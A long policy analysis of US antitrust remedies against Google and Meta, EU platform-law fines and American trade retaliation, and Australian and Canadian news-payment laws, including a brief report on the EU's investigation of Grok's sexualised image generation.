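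In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally tied DFP and AdX together. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, notes that she repeatedly called the arrangement "coercive". Publishers needed AdX to reach its advertisers, and they had to use DFP to get the full benefit of AdX.

The government again asked for a sale, this time of AdX. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) describes two further demands, that Google publish the code that makes DFP's final choice between ads and that it sell the rest of DFP if competition did not return. On 2 September 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's decision, Brinkema rejected all three demands in a two-page order and accepted most of the proposed behavioural remedies. Google must let rival exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as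 AdX, and may not steer advertisers' bids to its own products unless this serves the advertisers' stated goals. According to Montoya, the order runs for six years, rather than the fifteen the plaintiffs wanted.

The government had argued that rules would not be enough because Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. This is the usual argument for a structural remedy. If Google no longer owned the exchange, it would have no reason to favour it, and nobody would need to monitor whether it did. Montoya, who supports a sale, reports that Brinkema did not think courts should break up companies to gain that certainty. Brinkema expected behavioural remedies to achieve the same result with less disruption, and accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases. She also counted the lack of a committed buyer against the government, though interested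 companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Like Mehta, she considered AI and thought it could threaten the growth of this kind of advertising.

Some supporters of a break-up blame the government's lawyers more than the judges. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former state enforcer now at Princeton, told Hendrix (2026) in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that the agencies had concentrated on proving liability and lacked the engineering evidence to answer Google's claim that separating its systems would be nearly impossible. His criticism also applies to the search case, where the government presented no evidence that a sale of Android was feasible.

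### The appeals

Both sides have appealed in the search case. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

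The advertising case is at an earlier stage. The Justice Department praised Brinkema's remedies in September but did not rule out appealing her refusal to order a sale. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that by late October, publishers suing Google separately over the same business had urged a New York judge not to postpone their trial because of Google's own appeal.

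### Does a long case restrain a company anyway?

Barry Lynn runs the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that backed the government in both cases. He called the remedies cowardly, but he also told Hendrix that years of litigation had tied Google down like Gulliver and kept it from very disruptive mergers. People have long made a similar claim about Microsoft, the last American technology company a judge ordered to split up.

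The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for using its Windows monopoly to crush the rival web browser Netscape Navigator. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company to split into an operating systems business and an applications business. A year later the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld the core finding of illegal monopoly but threw out the break-up, because the trial judge had held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters, and because the appeals court had overturned some of his findings of liability. The Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, dropped its demand for a break-up and settled in November 2001, and Microsoft agreed to stop some of the conduct that had held back competing browsers. Ginsburg, the appeals court's chief judge, later wrote that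 the case had gone back for a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong". Mehta quoted that phrase when he refused to order Google to sell Chrome.

The best-known evidence that the antitrust case against Microsoft restrained the company comes from its co-founder, Bill Gates. He said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Android. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to blame the lawsuit rather than Microsoft's own mistakes. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, more than five years after the settlement.

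The evidence against this view is at least as good. The government first sued Microsoft in 1994 and settled that case with a consent decree. Microsoft began the conduct at issue in the second case at around the same time, so being sued and accepting restrictions had not made it cautious. Internet Explorer also overtook Netscape while the second case was under way, and soon had more than 90% of browser use.

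Google's conduct also suggests that a long case restrains the particular conduct on trial, mostly after the company has lost on liability. There is little evidence that it restrains a company more widely. After losing on liability, Google told Mehta that it had removed the exclusionary terms from its existing contracts, and Motorola has since agreed to install the AI search product Perplexity on new phones. But in March 2025, while both cases were pending, Google agreed to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition ever. Lynn could reply that Google avoided deals closer to search or advertising, but nobody can count the mergers a company decided not to attempt.

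### Bargaining over Instagram

FTC v. Meta shows how the two sides bargain when a break-up is still possible. The FTC sued Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2020. It claimed that the company had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and asked the court to separate both from the company.

The trial in the FTC's antitrust case against Meta began in April 2025. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg had called the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, in late March and offered $450 million to settle. The FTC had demanded $30 billion. Ferguson would reportedly not accept less than $18 billion and a consent decree, and Meta raised its offer to nearly $1 billion. Zuckerberg also visited the White House and pressed Trump and his aides for a settlement, but the two sides did not reach one.

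The FTC demanded billions of dollars from Meta, which it could not have won at trial. Its suit sought a break-up, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision the FTC was suing under does not allow courts to award money. The agency could ask for billions only because Meta risked losing Instagram. Meta also had a good reason to approach the White House, because a deal with the federal government would have ended the matter. Courts had already dismissed a parallel case by the states because the states had waited too long to sue.

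If a forced sale would have cost Meta a hypothetical $100 billion, paying $18 billion to avoid one would have made sense only if Meta thought the chance of a sale was above 18%. Its offer of under $1 billion suggests that it thought the chance was far lower, although it may have been willing to pay more than it offered.

Meta won the FTC's antitrust case against it in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the decision, not just in the past. He found that it had failed to do so because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Delay hurt the government more in this case than in the Google search case, where the arrival of new competitors led to a milder remedy but did not change the verdict.

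### What antitrust can threaten

A break-up is one of the largest losses the government can threaten a company with, but judges have become very reluctant to order one. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The agencies also generally cannot impose the smaller penalty of a fine on a monopolist in a civil case, whereas European regulators have fined Google billions of euros.

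The cases are also slow. The search case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies, the advertising case more than three and a half, and the Meta case almost five to reach a verdict. The D.C. Circuit observed in its Microsoft ruling that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry", because by then the products and the competitors may have changed. During the case, the company keeps most of the profits from the conduct on trial.

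A hypothetical example shows how court review and delay reduce the threat of a break-up. Suppose a break-up would cost a company $100 billion. There is a 60% chance that the government proves its case, a 20% chance that the judge then orders a break-up, and a 50% chance that the order survives appeal. The chance of a break-up is therefore 6%, and the expected loss is $6 billion. If the break-up would happen six years from now and the company discounts future losses at 10% a year, avoiding the risk is worth about $3.4 billion today.

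That is still a lot of money, and it excludes the more likely consequences of losing. A company found liable will probably face behavioural remedies even if it avoids a forced sale, and private plaintiffs can use the finding to seek damages, as the publishers suing Google are doing.

Antitrust is less useful for extracting favours than these sums suggest, because the federal government often cannot end a case alone. States are also plaintiffs in both Google cases. In October 2026 they separately asked the D.C. Circuit to ban Google from paying to be the default, arguing that it could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Even if Google reached a deal with the White House, the states could continue, as Massachusetts did after the Justice Department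 settled with Microsoft.

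## European platform law and the American response

The European Union wrote its two main platform laws partly to avoid the delays of antitrust litigation. The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, fined Google over its Android system in 2018, and Google lost its final appeal only in July 2026. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), both from 2022, impose duties on the largest platforms before any accusation of wrongdoing. The Commission only has to show that a company failed to do what the law requires, not prove an illegal monopoly as the US government had to do against Google.

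Most of the companies with the heaviest obligations under European platform law are American, and since 2025 the US government has threatened to retaliate for European fines.

### Duties and maximum fines

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion or has EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance (TikTok's Chinese owner) and Booking (the American parent of a Dutch travel site). Since March 2024 the first gatekeepers have had to follow the DMA's rules, which, for example, bar them from ranking their own services above those of rivals and require them to let app developers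 tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to nearly every online service that hosts or passes on what users post. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an outside audit.

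A company can break the DSA just by assessing its risks carelessly, as the Commission found the Chinese marketplace Temu had done. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Temu's assessment "lacks specificity" and underestimated concrete risks (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA and 10% under the DMA, or 20% for a repeat DMA offence. If a gatekeeper breaks the DMA systematically, the Commission can also order it to sell part of its business. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, so a first DMA fine on it could reach $40 billion.

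### The fines so far

The Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025, against Apple for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers and against Meta for making users either pay or accept tracking. That September it fined Google a much larger amount under the EU's older antitrust law, for favouring its own advertising technology. In December 2025 X became the first company fined under the DSA, over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers data.

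The Commission issued four more fines in 2026. It fined Temu in May and another Chinese marketplace, AliExpress, on 20 July, for failing to curb unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026). Three days later it fined Google twice under the DMA, €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results and €430 million for its restrictions on app developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

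| Company | Date | Law | Fine | Share of worldwide turnover | Share of maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | April 2025 | DMA | €500 million | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Meta | April 2025 | DMA | €200 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Google (advertising) | September 2025 | Antitrust law | €2.95 billion | 1.0% | 10% |
| X | December 2025 | DSA | €120 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| Temu | May 2026 | DSA | €200 million | About 0.4% | 6–7% |
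| AliExpress | July 2026 | DSA | €550 million | About 0.4% | About 7% |
| Google (search) | July 2026 | DMA | €460 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google (app store) | July 2026 | DMA | €430 million | 0.12% | 1.2% |

The percentages are estimates based on each company's revenue in the year before the fine. For Temu and AliExpress, the revenue is that of their parent companies, PDD and Alibaba.

All four DMA fines are between 1% and 2% of the legal maximum. The new law has made it easier for the Commission to establish a breach, but the fines under it have been much smaller than the one Google received under the old law.

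X may be the exception, depending on whose turnover is used to calculate the maximum fine. The European Commission's decision, which Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026, has a chapter on who the "provider" of X is. If only X's own revenue counted, and this private company made a hypothetical $2.5 billion a year, the maximum would be $150 million, close to the actual fine of about $137 million. If Elon Musk's other companies counted too, the fine would be a small fraction of the maximum.

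### What companies changed and what they withheld

The fines matter less to these companies than the orders that come with them. In July, the Commission gave Google 60 days to comply. After that, the DMA allows penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For Alphabet this is about $55 million a day, so 18 days of delay could cost as much as both July fines.

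Most of the companies have made or promised changes. Apple appealed, but in June 2025 it loosened its rules on links to outside offers and introduced new fees. Meta agreed to offer European users a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Temu promised to measure whether its precautions work and to examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). X is challenging its fine in court, but in July the Commission accepted its plan to correct the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

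Before the Commission fined it, Google had revised its terms for app developers and was testing new ways of displaying shopping, hotel and flight results. The Commission called the search changes "substantial progress" but fined Google for its earlier conduct.

Google says that Europeans are worse off as a result. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the DMA forces the company to remove features such as instant prices for hotels and flights. Google also claims that bookings fell sharply where it stopped showing such results, and that the affected countries lost tourism revenue (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*). A drop in bookings through Google is plausible, but it doesn't show that fewer people travelled, since some may have booked through the rival sites the rule is meant to help.

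Other companies have temporarily kept new products out of Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the US. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features until spring 2025 and live translation on AirPods until the end of that year, and blamed the DMA for both delays. Such delays are a mild form of the exit threat. They annoy customers, who may blame the regulator, and the company gives up far less than it would by leaving a market of 450 million people. All three products eventually arrived, which suggests that reaching European customers mattered more to the companies than punishing regulators.

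### Washington's response

American companies have gained more from their government's help than from threatening to withhold products. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and rules. On 5 September, the day of the advertising fine, he threatened the EU with an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (The Washington Times, 2025). Section 301 lets the US impose tariffs and other penalties on countries whose trade practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Trump called the fine unfair, although his Justice Department was asking a judge to break up the same Google business.

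In December 2025 the administration broadened its threats from tariffs on goods to restrictions on European service companies. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) named the logistics company DHL, the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral AI among firms that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

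A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The others ran groups that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. The bans could discourage researchers whose findings regulators rely on, and officials who expect to travel to the US after leaving office. They could not directly change any Commission decision, because none of the five held public office at the time.

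The largest threat came after the July 2026 fines. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said they created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). He also said the EU's fines on Google exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. That total must include older fines, because the July fines came to less than 0.5% of the annual budget. The next day Trump announced an immediate investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff, according to Superville and Binkley's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Trump also said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". A Google spokesman thanked the administration for its engagement.

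Tariffs are strong counter-leverage because they can cost Europe far more than the fines bring in. The eight fines in the table total about €5.4 billion. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the US in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would come to about €5.3 billion a year. American importers would pay much of that, but European exporters would lose sales. In *Trump Threatens Huge Retaliatory Tariffs on the EU*, Feng (2026) quotes Yan Guangpu, a Chinese trade specialist, who points out that the affected exporters may have nothing to do with technology. They would then have a reason to lobby against enforcing a law that does not apply to them.

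In September 2026 the US Justice Department also applied to support X's challenge to its fine in the EU's General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). X argues that the Commission's procedure was flawed and biased, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu 200 million under the DSA* notes. A tariff threat gives the EU a reason not to enforce its rules, whereas help in court makes the fine less likely to survive.

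American supporters of retaliation say that European law targets American companies. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, sets out grounds for tariffs. Six of the seven gatekeepers are American and none has a European parent, which gives the argument some support. But the criteria for gatekeepers are size and number of users, and few European platforms are large enough to qualify. The argument is weaker for the DSA, since its two largest fines went to AliExpress and Temu, neither of which is American.

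### Did the pressure slow enforcement?

The Commission denies that American pressure affects its decisions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September 2026 that it enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" and that making such laws is Europe's "sovereign right". The Commission says it based Google's July fines on the seriousness, duration and recurrence of the breaches.

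The timing of the European Commission's cases gives some reason to think that American pressure has slowed enforcement. The Commission opened DMA investigations into Apple, Meta and Google on 25 March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta after 13 months but took 28 to fine Google, although its target under the law is 12. Most of the extra time came after Trump's first Section 301 threat. The Commission also reportedly held back Google's advertising fine in early September 2025 after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The EU was then waiting for Washington to cut its tariff on European cars. The Commission announced the fine a few days later.

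However, the Commission is often slow even when no one in Washington objects. It opened its case against AliExpress in March 2024 and also took 28 months to impose a fine. Google offered changes throughout its case, and negotiating over them takes time. The short delay to the advertising fine is better evidence of American influence because the trade dispute reportedly caused the delay.

The size of the fines is harder to interpret. Temu and AliExpress paid about three times as large a share of turnover as Apple, Meta or Google did under the DMA, as one would expect if American protection worked. But the two groups broke different laws, and Google's advertising fine was a larger share of turnover than either Chinese company's. The fines on Apple and Meta could also be low because these were the first cases under a new law.

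The Commission has continued to act despite the pressure. American lawmakers asked Trump for a trade investigation into both laws (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026), and the Commission fined Google two days later. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements seen billions of times in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission opened that case in April 2024, and Meta can still respond before any fine.

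EU leaders said throughout the 2025 trade talks that their digital laws were not up for negotiation. In April 2026, however, Greer said that the two governments were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". These discussions are a less visible gain for Washington than a dropped case. They could lead to softer interpretations of the law that outsiders would find hard to trace to American pressure.

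The tariff threat was still unresolved in early December 2026. On 25 November USTR found the practices of 14 economies unreasonable under Section 301 and proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The stated ground is excess manufacturing capacity, not digital regulation (USTR, 2026). But the public can comment until 5 January 2027, and the administration could still change the rate in return for concessions on other matters, including digital rules.

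### Grok and the limits of platform law

The Commission can use its platform laws against an AI system that is part of a large platform. Google has proposed ways to apply the July search decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its AI-generated answers to searches. The most serious test so far concerns Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head the US government had just barred, estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children. X restricted the editing of pictures of real people in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and authorities in Britain and California began investigations. On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X had properly assessed and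 reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

X's own risk reports may be the best evidence against it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms could not leave a chatbot out of their reports by treating it as a separate product.

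The case was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle asks what the Commission can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if it cannot enforce the law against plainly illegal images. The comparison is fair, and the US government would also find it harder to call this case censorship. But ten months is not long for a DSA case. The Commission took almost two years to fine X over blue checkmarks and related breaches.

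The DSA would not give the Commission as much power over a company that only sells access to a model as it has over large platforms. A chatbot can fall under the strictest rules if it works as a search engine with enough users, and by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search feature was above the threshold of 45 million users in 2025. But those rules cover the service people use, not how a company trains or tests the model behind it.

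### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU regulates AI models through its AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market.

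The law places stricter duties on developers of models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations could do so. These developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

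Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined at most $600 million, which is small for a company that spends many times that on computing. The Commission's stronger power is to order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU.

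This power is credible only if Europe can do without the model. Some developers have already shown that they can forgo the European market for a time. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-processing models from the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. A decision in Washington can also cut off European customers, as happened to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. If the Commission acted against an American developer, the US could retaliate against Mistral AI, which it has already named as a possible target.

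## News payment laws in Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada both wanted Google and Meta to pay publishers for the news on their services, and backed the demand with compulsory arbitration. Meta removed news from its services in both countries, whereas in Europe Apple and Meta only delayed launching products. Google has paid publishers in both countries. Meta paid in Australia for about three years and then stopped, and it has never paid under the Canadian law.

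### Australia's unused threat

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code became law in March 2021, after the country's competition regulator found that publishers needed Google and Facebook more than either company needed any one publisher. The Code imposes duties on a company only after the Treasurer, the minister in charge of economic policy, designates one of its services. The company must then negotiate with any registered news business that asks. If they cannot agree on a price, each side submits one final offer, and an arbitration panel must normally choose one.

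An extreme offer is likely to lose under this format. If the panel thinks A$12 million is fair, a publisher asking for A$20 million will probably beat a platform offering A$2 million. A designated platform also could not know in advance how many publishers would ask for money. Breaking the rules could cost it up to 10% of its Australian turnover.

No Australian treasurer ever designated a platform. Companies could avoid designation by signing enough deals with news publishers first, so the threat alone led them to pay.

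In January 2021, Google's Australian head told senators that the company would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine from the country if the news payment bill passed unchanged. Microsoft then offered to expand its rival search engine, Bing, so Google could lose its Australian users permanently if it left. By mid-February, Google was signing deals with Australia's largest publishers.

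Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February 2021, the day after the lower house passed the bill, and stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform. It also blanked the pages of health departments, fire services and charities, which it said was a mistake. Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. Under the amendments, the Treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals and give it a month's notice before designating it, and mediation would come before arbitration. Facebook restored news and began signing deals of its own.

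The government could still threaten arbitration, but Meta kept much control over whom it paid. It refused to negotiate with the public broadcaster SBS or with The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. Henderson (2026), in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, counts more than 30 deals by the two companies, reportedly worth about A$250 million a year. That total is uncertain because the terms are confidential and Henderson is a senator for the coalition that introduced the Code.

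In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, saying that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Henderson told the Senate that Meta had broken the law, but the Code did not require it to pay unless it was designated. The government could have designated Meta, but that threat had worked only while Meta wanted to keep news on its services, because a platform could escape the Code by removing news. Meta had already shown that it was willing to do this.

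### Canada's Online News Act

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. The Act uses the same kind of arbitration, but it applies automatically to any search engine or social network that is large enough and makes news available, without a minister having to name the company. A company can avoid arbitration if the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, exempts it for having made fair deals with a wide range of outlets.

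In September 2023 the Canadian government estimated that its draft rules would require about C$172 million a year from Google and C$62 million from Meta. Google had said it would remove links to Canadian news, but in late November, three weeks before the Online News Act took effect, it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single organisation that divides the money among news outlets. This was 42% less than the government's estimate, and Google avoided separate negotiations with hundreds of publishers. The five-year arrangement expires in 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* by the Canadian media policy blogger howardalaw (2026).

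Meta said it would block news in Canada rather than pay. On 5 July 2023 the federal government announced that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram, where it had been spending about C$10 million a year. Meta began the block on 1 August anyway. Later that month wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, and ministers demanded that Meta restore news so that people could share information about the fires, but Meta refused. The block was still in place in November 2026, more than three years later (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*).

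Meta's block on news is incomplete. According to howardalaw, Meta lets some smaller outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day. The Act covers any large platform that makes news available, so these posts could bring Meta under it. A legal challenge on this point had been before the CRTC for 290 days by 21 November 2026. If the regulator decides that Meta still carries news, Meta will have to block it more strictly or face the duties it was trying to avoid.

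### What the block cost

A 2024 study by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, compared Facebook activity before and after the block. It covered the pages of about 1,000 news publishers and 185 political commentators, as well as 600 political groups. The group's second report, a year after the block began, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Their engagement across all social media had fallen by 43%, so other platforms had not made up for the loss. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting.

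These figures do not measure the outlets' lost revenue or readership, since a person who stops liking a newspaper's posts may still visit its website. Meta had also been showing less news in other countries, which could account for some of the decline. But a loss this large, beginning when the block did, must be mostly due to it.

Meta lost much less. At the end of August 2023, Reuters reported that Canadians were using Facebook about as often and for as long as before, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Those figures cover only the first few weeks, but the Observatory's first study covered a longer period and found that the political groups stayed active. Their members posted screenshots of articles instead of links, and reactions to images tripled, which roughly made up for the lost engagement with news posts. Meta therefore kept much of the discussion that news had generated,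 while publishers lost the links that brought readers to their sites.

The block may also have changed which sources people saw. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the block to 6.9% in the 90 days after. That share could have risen without people engaging with more unreliable posts, because a 70% fall in engagement with reliable outlets alone would produce the same increase.

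### Why Google paid and Meta left

In both countries a company could avoid the law by dropping news, so the most it could lose by refusing to pay was the value of news to its service. That value set the ceiling on L in the compliance model, and for Meta it was low. If Meta earned a hypothetical C$3 billion a year in Canada, paying C$62 million would have cost it about 2% of its revenue. Dropping news would have been cheaper unless it drove away more than 2% of the business, and the usage data showed little sign of that.

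Google had more reason to keep news, because someone who can't find election coverage on it may try Bing. The evidence on how much news is worth to Google is mixed. In March 2025, Google reported a test in which it hid European publishers' news from 1% of its users in eight EU countries for about two and a half months. It found no measurable change in advertising revenue and a drop in use of less than 1%. Google had an interest in this result, because publishers were asking it for money. A short test that users did not know about also cannot show what would happen if a search engine became known for having no news. But if the result is even roughly right, the value of news does not fully explain why Google paid. The lower, fixed price probably mattered too. Google was also on trial in Washington over its search monopoly in autumn 2023, which made it a bad time to remove news from a whole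 country's search results.

Both companies also had to consider whether other governments would copy the law. By mid-2023 legislators in California and New Zealand were working on similar bills. If paying in Canada led five other markets of the same size to demand the same amount, Meta would pay C$372 million a year instead of C$62 million. Refusing would then make sense even if news in Canada were worth C$100 million a year to Meta. By keeping a block in place for years, Meta would also show other governments what to expect.

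The same reasoning applied in Australia in 2021, yet Meta restored news there after eight days. Unlike Canada's law, the Australian bill had not yet passed when Meta blocked news, so the government could offer amendments in return for ending the block. Meta could then choose its own deals and avoid designation, whereas in Canada a regulator would have had to approve its deals. Meta was also still promoting news in 2021, with a section of Facebook devoted to it, but was cutting back by 2023.

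### Australia's levy

Australia has since changed its law so that platforms can no longer avoid paying by dropping news. The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive in December 2024, Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, and it took effect a week later (ATO, *News bargaining incentive*). Large social media and search companies must pay 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million a year, whether or not they carry news. The levy is expected to apply to Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, describes it as a price on refusing to negotiate.

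Companies can reduce the charge to zero by paying publishers. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), each dollar they spend on deals with large news groups cuts the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar they spend on deals with small and medium-sized groups cuts it by A$2. They need deals with at least eight groups, and deals with any one group can offset no more than a quarter of the charge.

A hypothetical company with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue would face a charge of A$55 million. It could cancel the charge by spending about A$37 million on deals with large publishers, or A$27.5 million on deals with small ones, saving at least A$18 million. To avoid being subject to the charge at all, it would have to shrink its Australian business below the law's thresholds.

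Because of the discount, publishers as a group would receive more if the companies refused to make deals, though some publishers could do better from their own deals. The tax is expected to raise up to US$215 million a year, or about A$300 million (Maguire, 2026, *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*). If the companies offset all of that with deals, publishers would receive A$150 million to A$200 million, less than the reported value of the old agreements. If the companies refused, the whole A$300 million would go to the news industry, mostly in proportion to the number of journalists each outlet employs.

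Publishers strongly influenced the final terms. Days before introducing the bill, the government cut the maximum share for a single outlet from 25% to 17%, then reversed the cut after Nine and News Corp objected (AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026)). It also raised the number of required deals from the four it first proposed to eight, which helped smaller publishers.

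The levy may become easier to avoid as search changes. According to JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), it covers search engines that use a large language model to summarise results, but not services that rely solely or mainly on such models. A company could in theory pay less by moving its users from search to a chatbot, without leaving Australia or giving up news.

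It is too early to say whether the levy will lead Meta to resume negotiations. The law applies from the 2025–26 financial year. According to KPMG, companies must file returns within six months of the year's end, so the first are due around the end of December 2026.

### American pressure on both laws

Meta can't avoid the levy by removing news from its platforms, as it usually does, but it can still get help from the US government. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that introduced a digital services tax on American companies (Sydney Sun, *Trump warns EU over digital services taxes*). Australia passed its levy eight weeks later. By the end of August some Republicans were calling for retaliation against "loser country" Australia (Gao 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

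The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, argues in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the levy mainly hits American companies. It also argues that the discount for paying Australian publishers breaks Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which restricts tax advantages tied to buying domestic content. Its other objection is that a company must pay even if it carries no news, which is true and weakens the claim that the levy is payment for using news. But the government designed the levy this way because Meta had used the link between news and payment to avoid paying.

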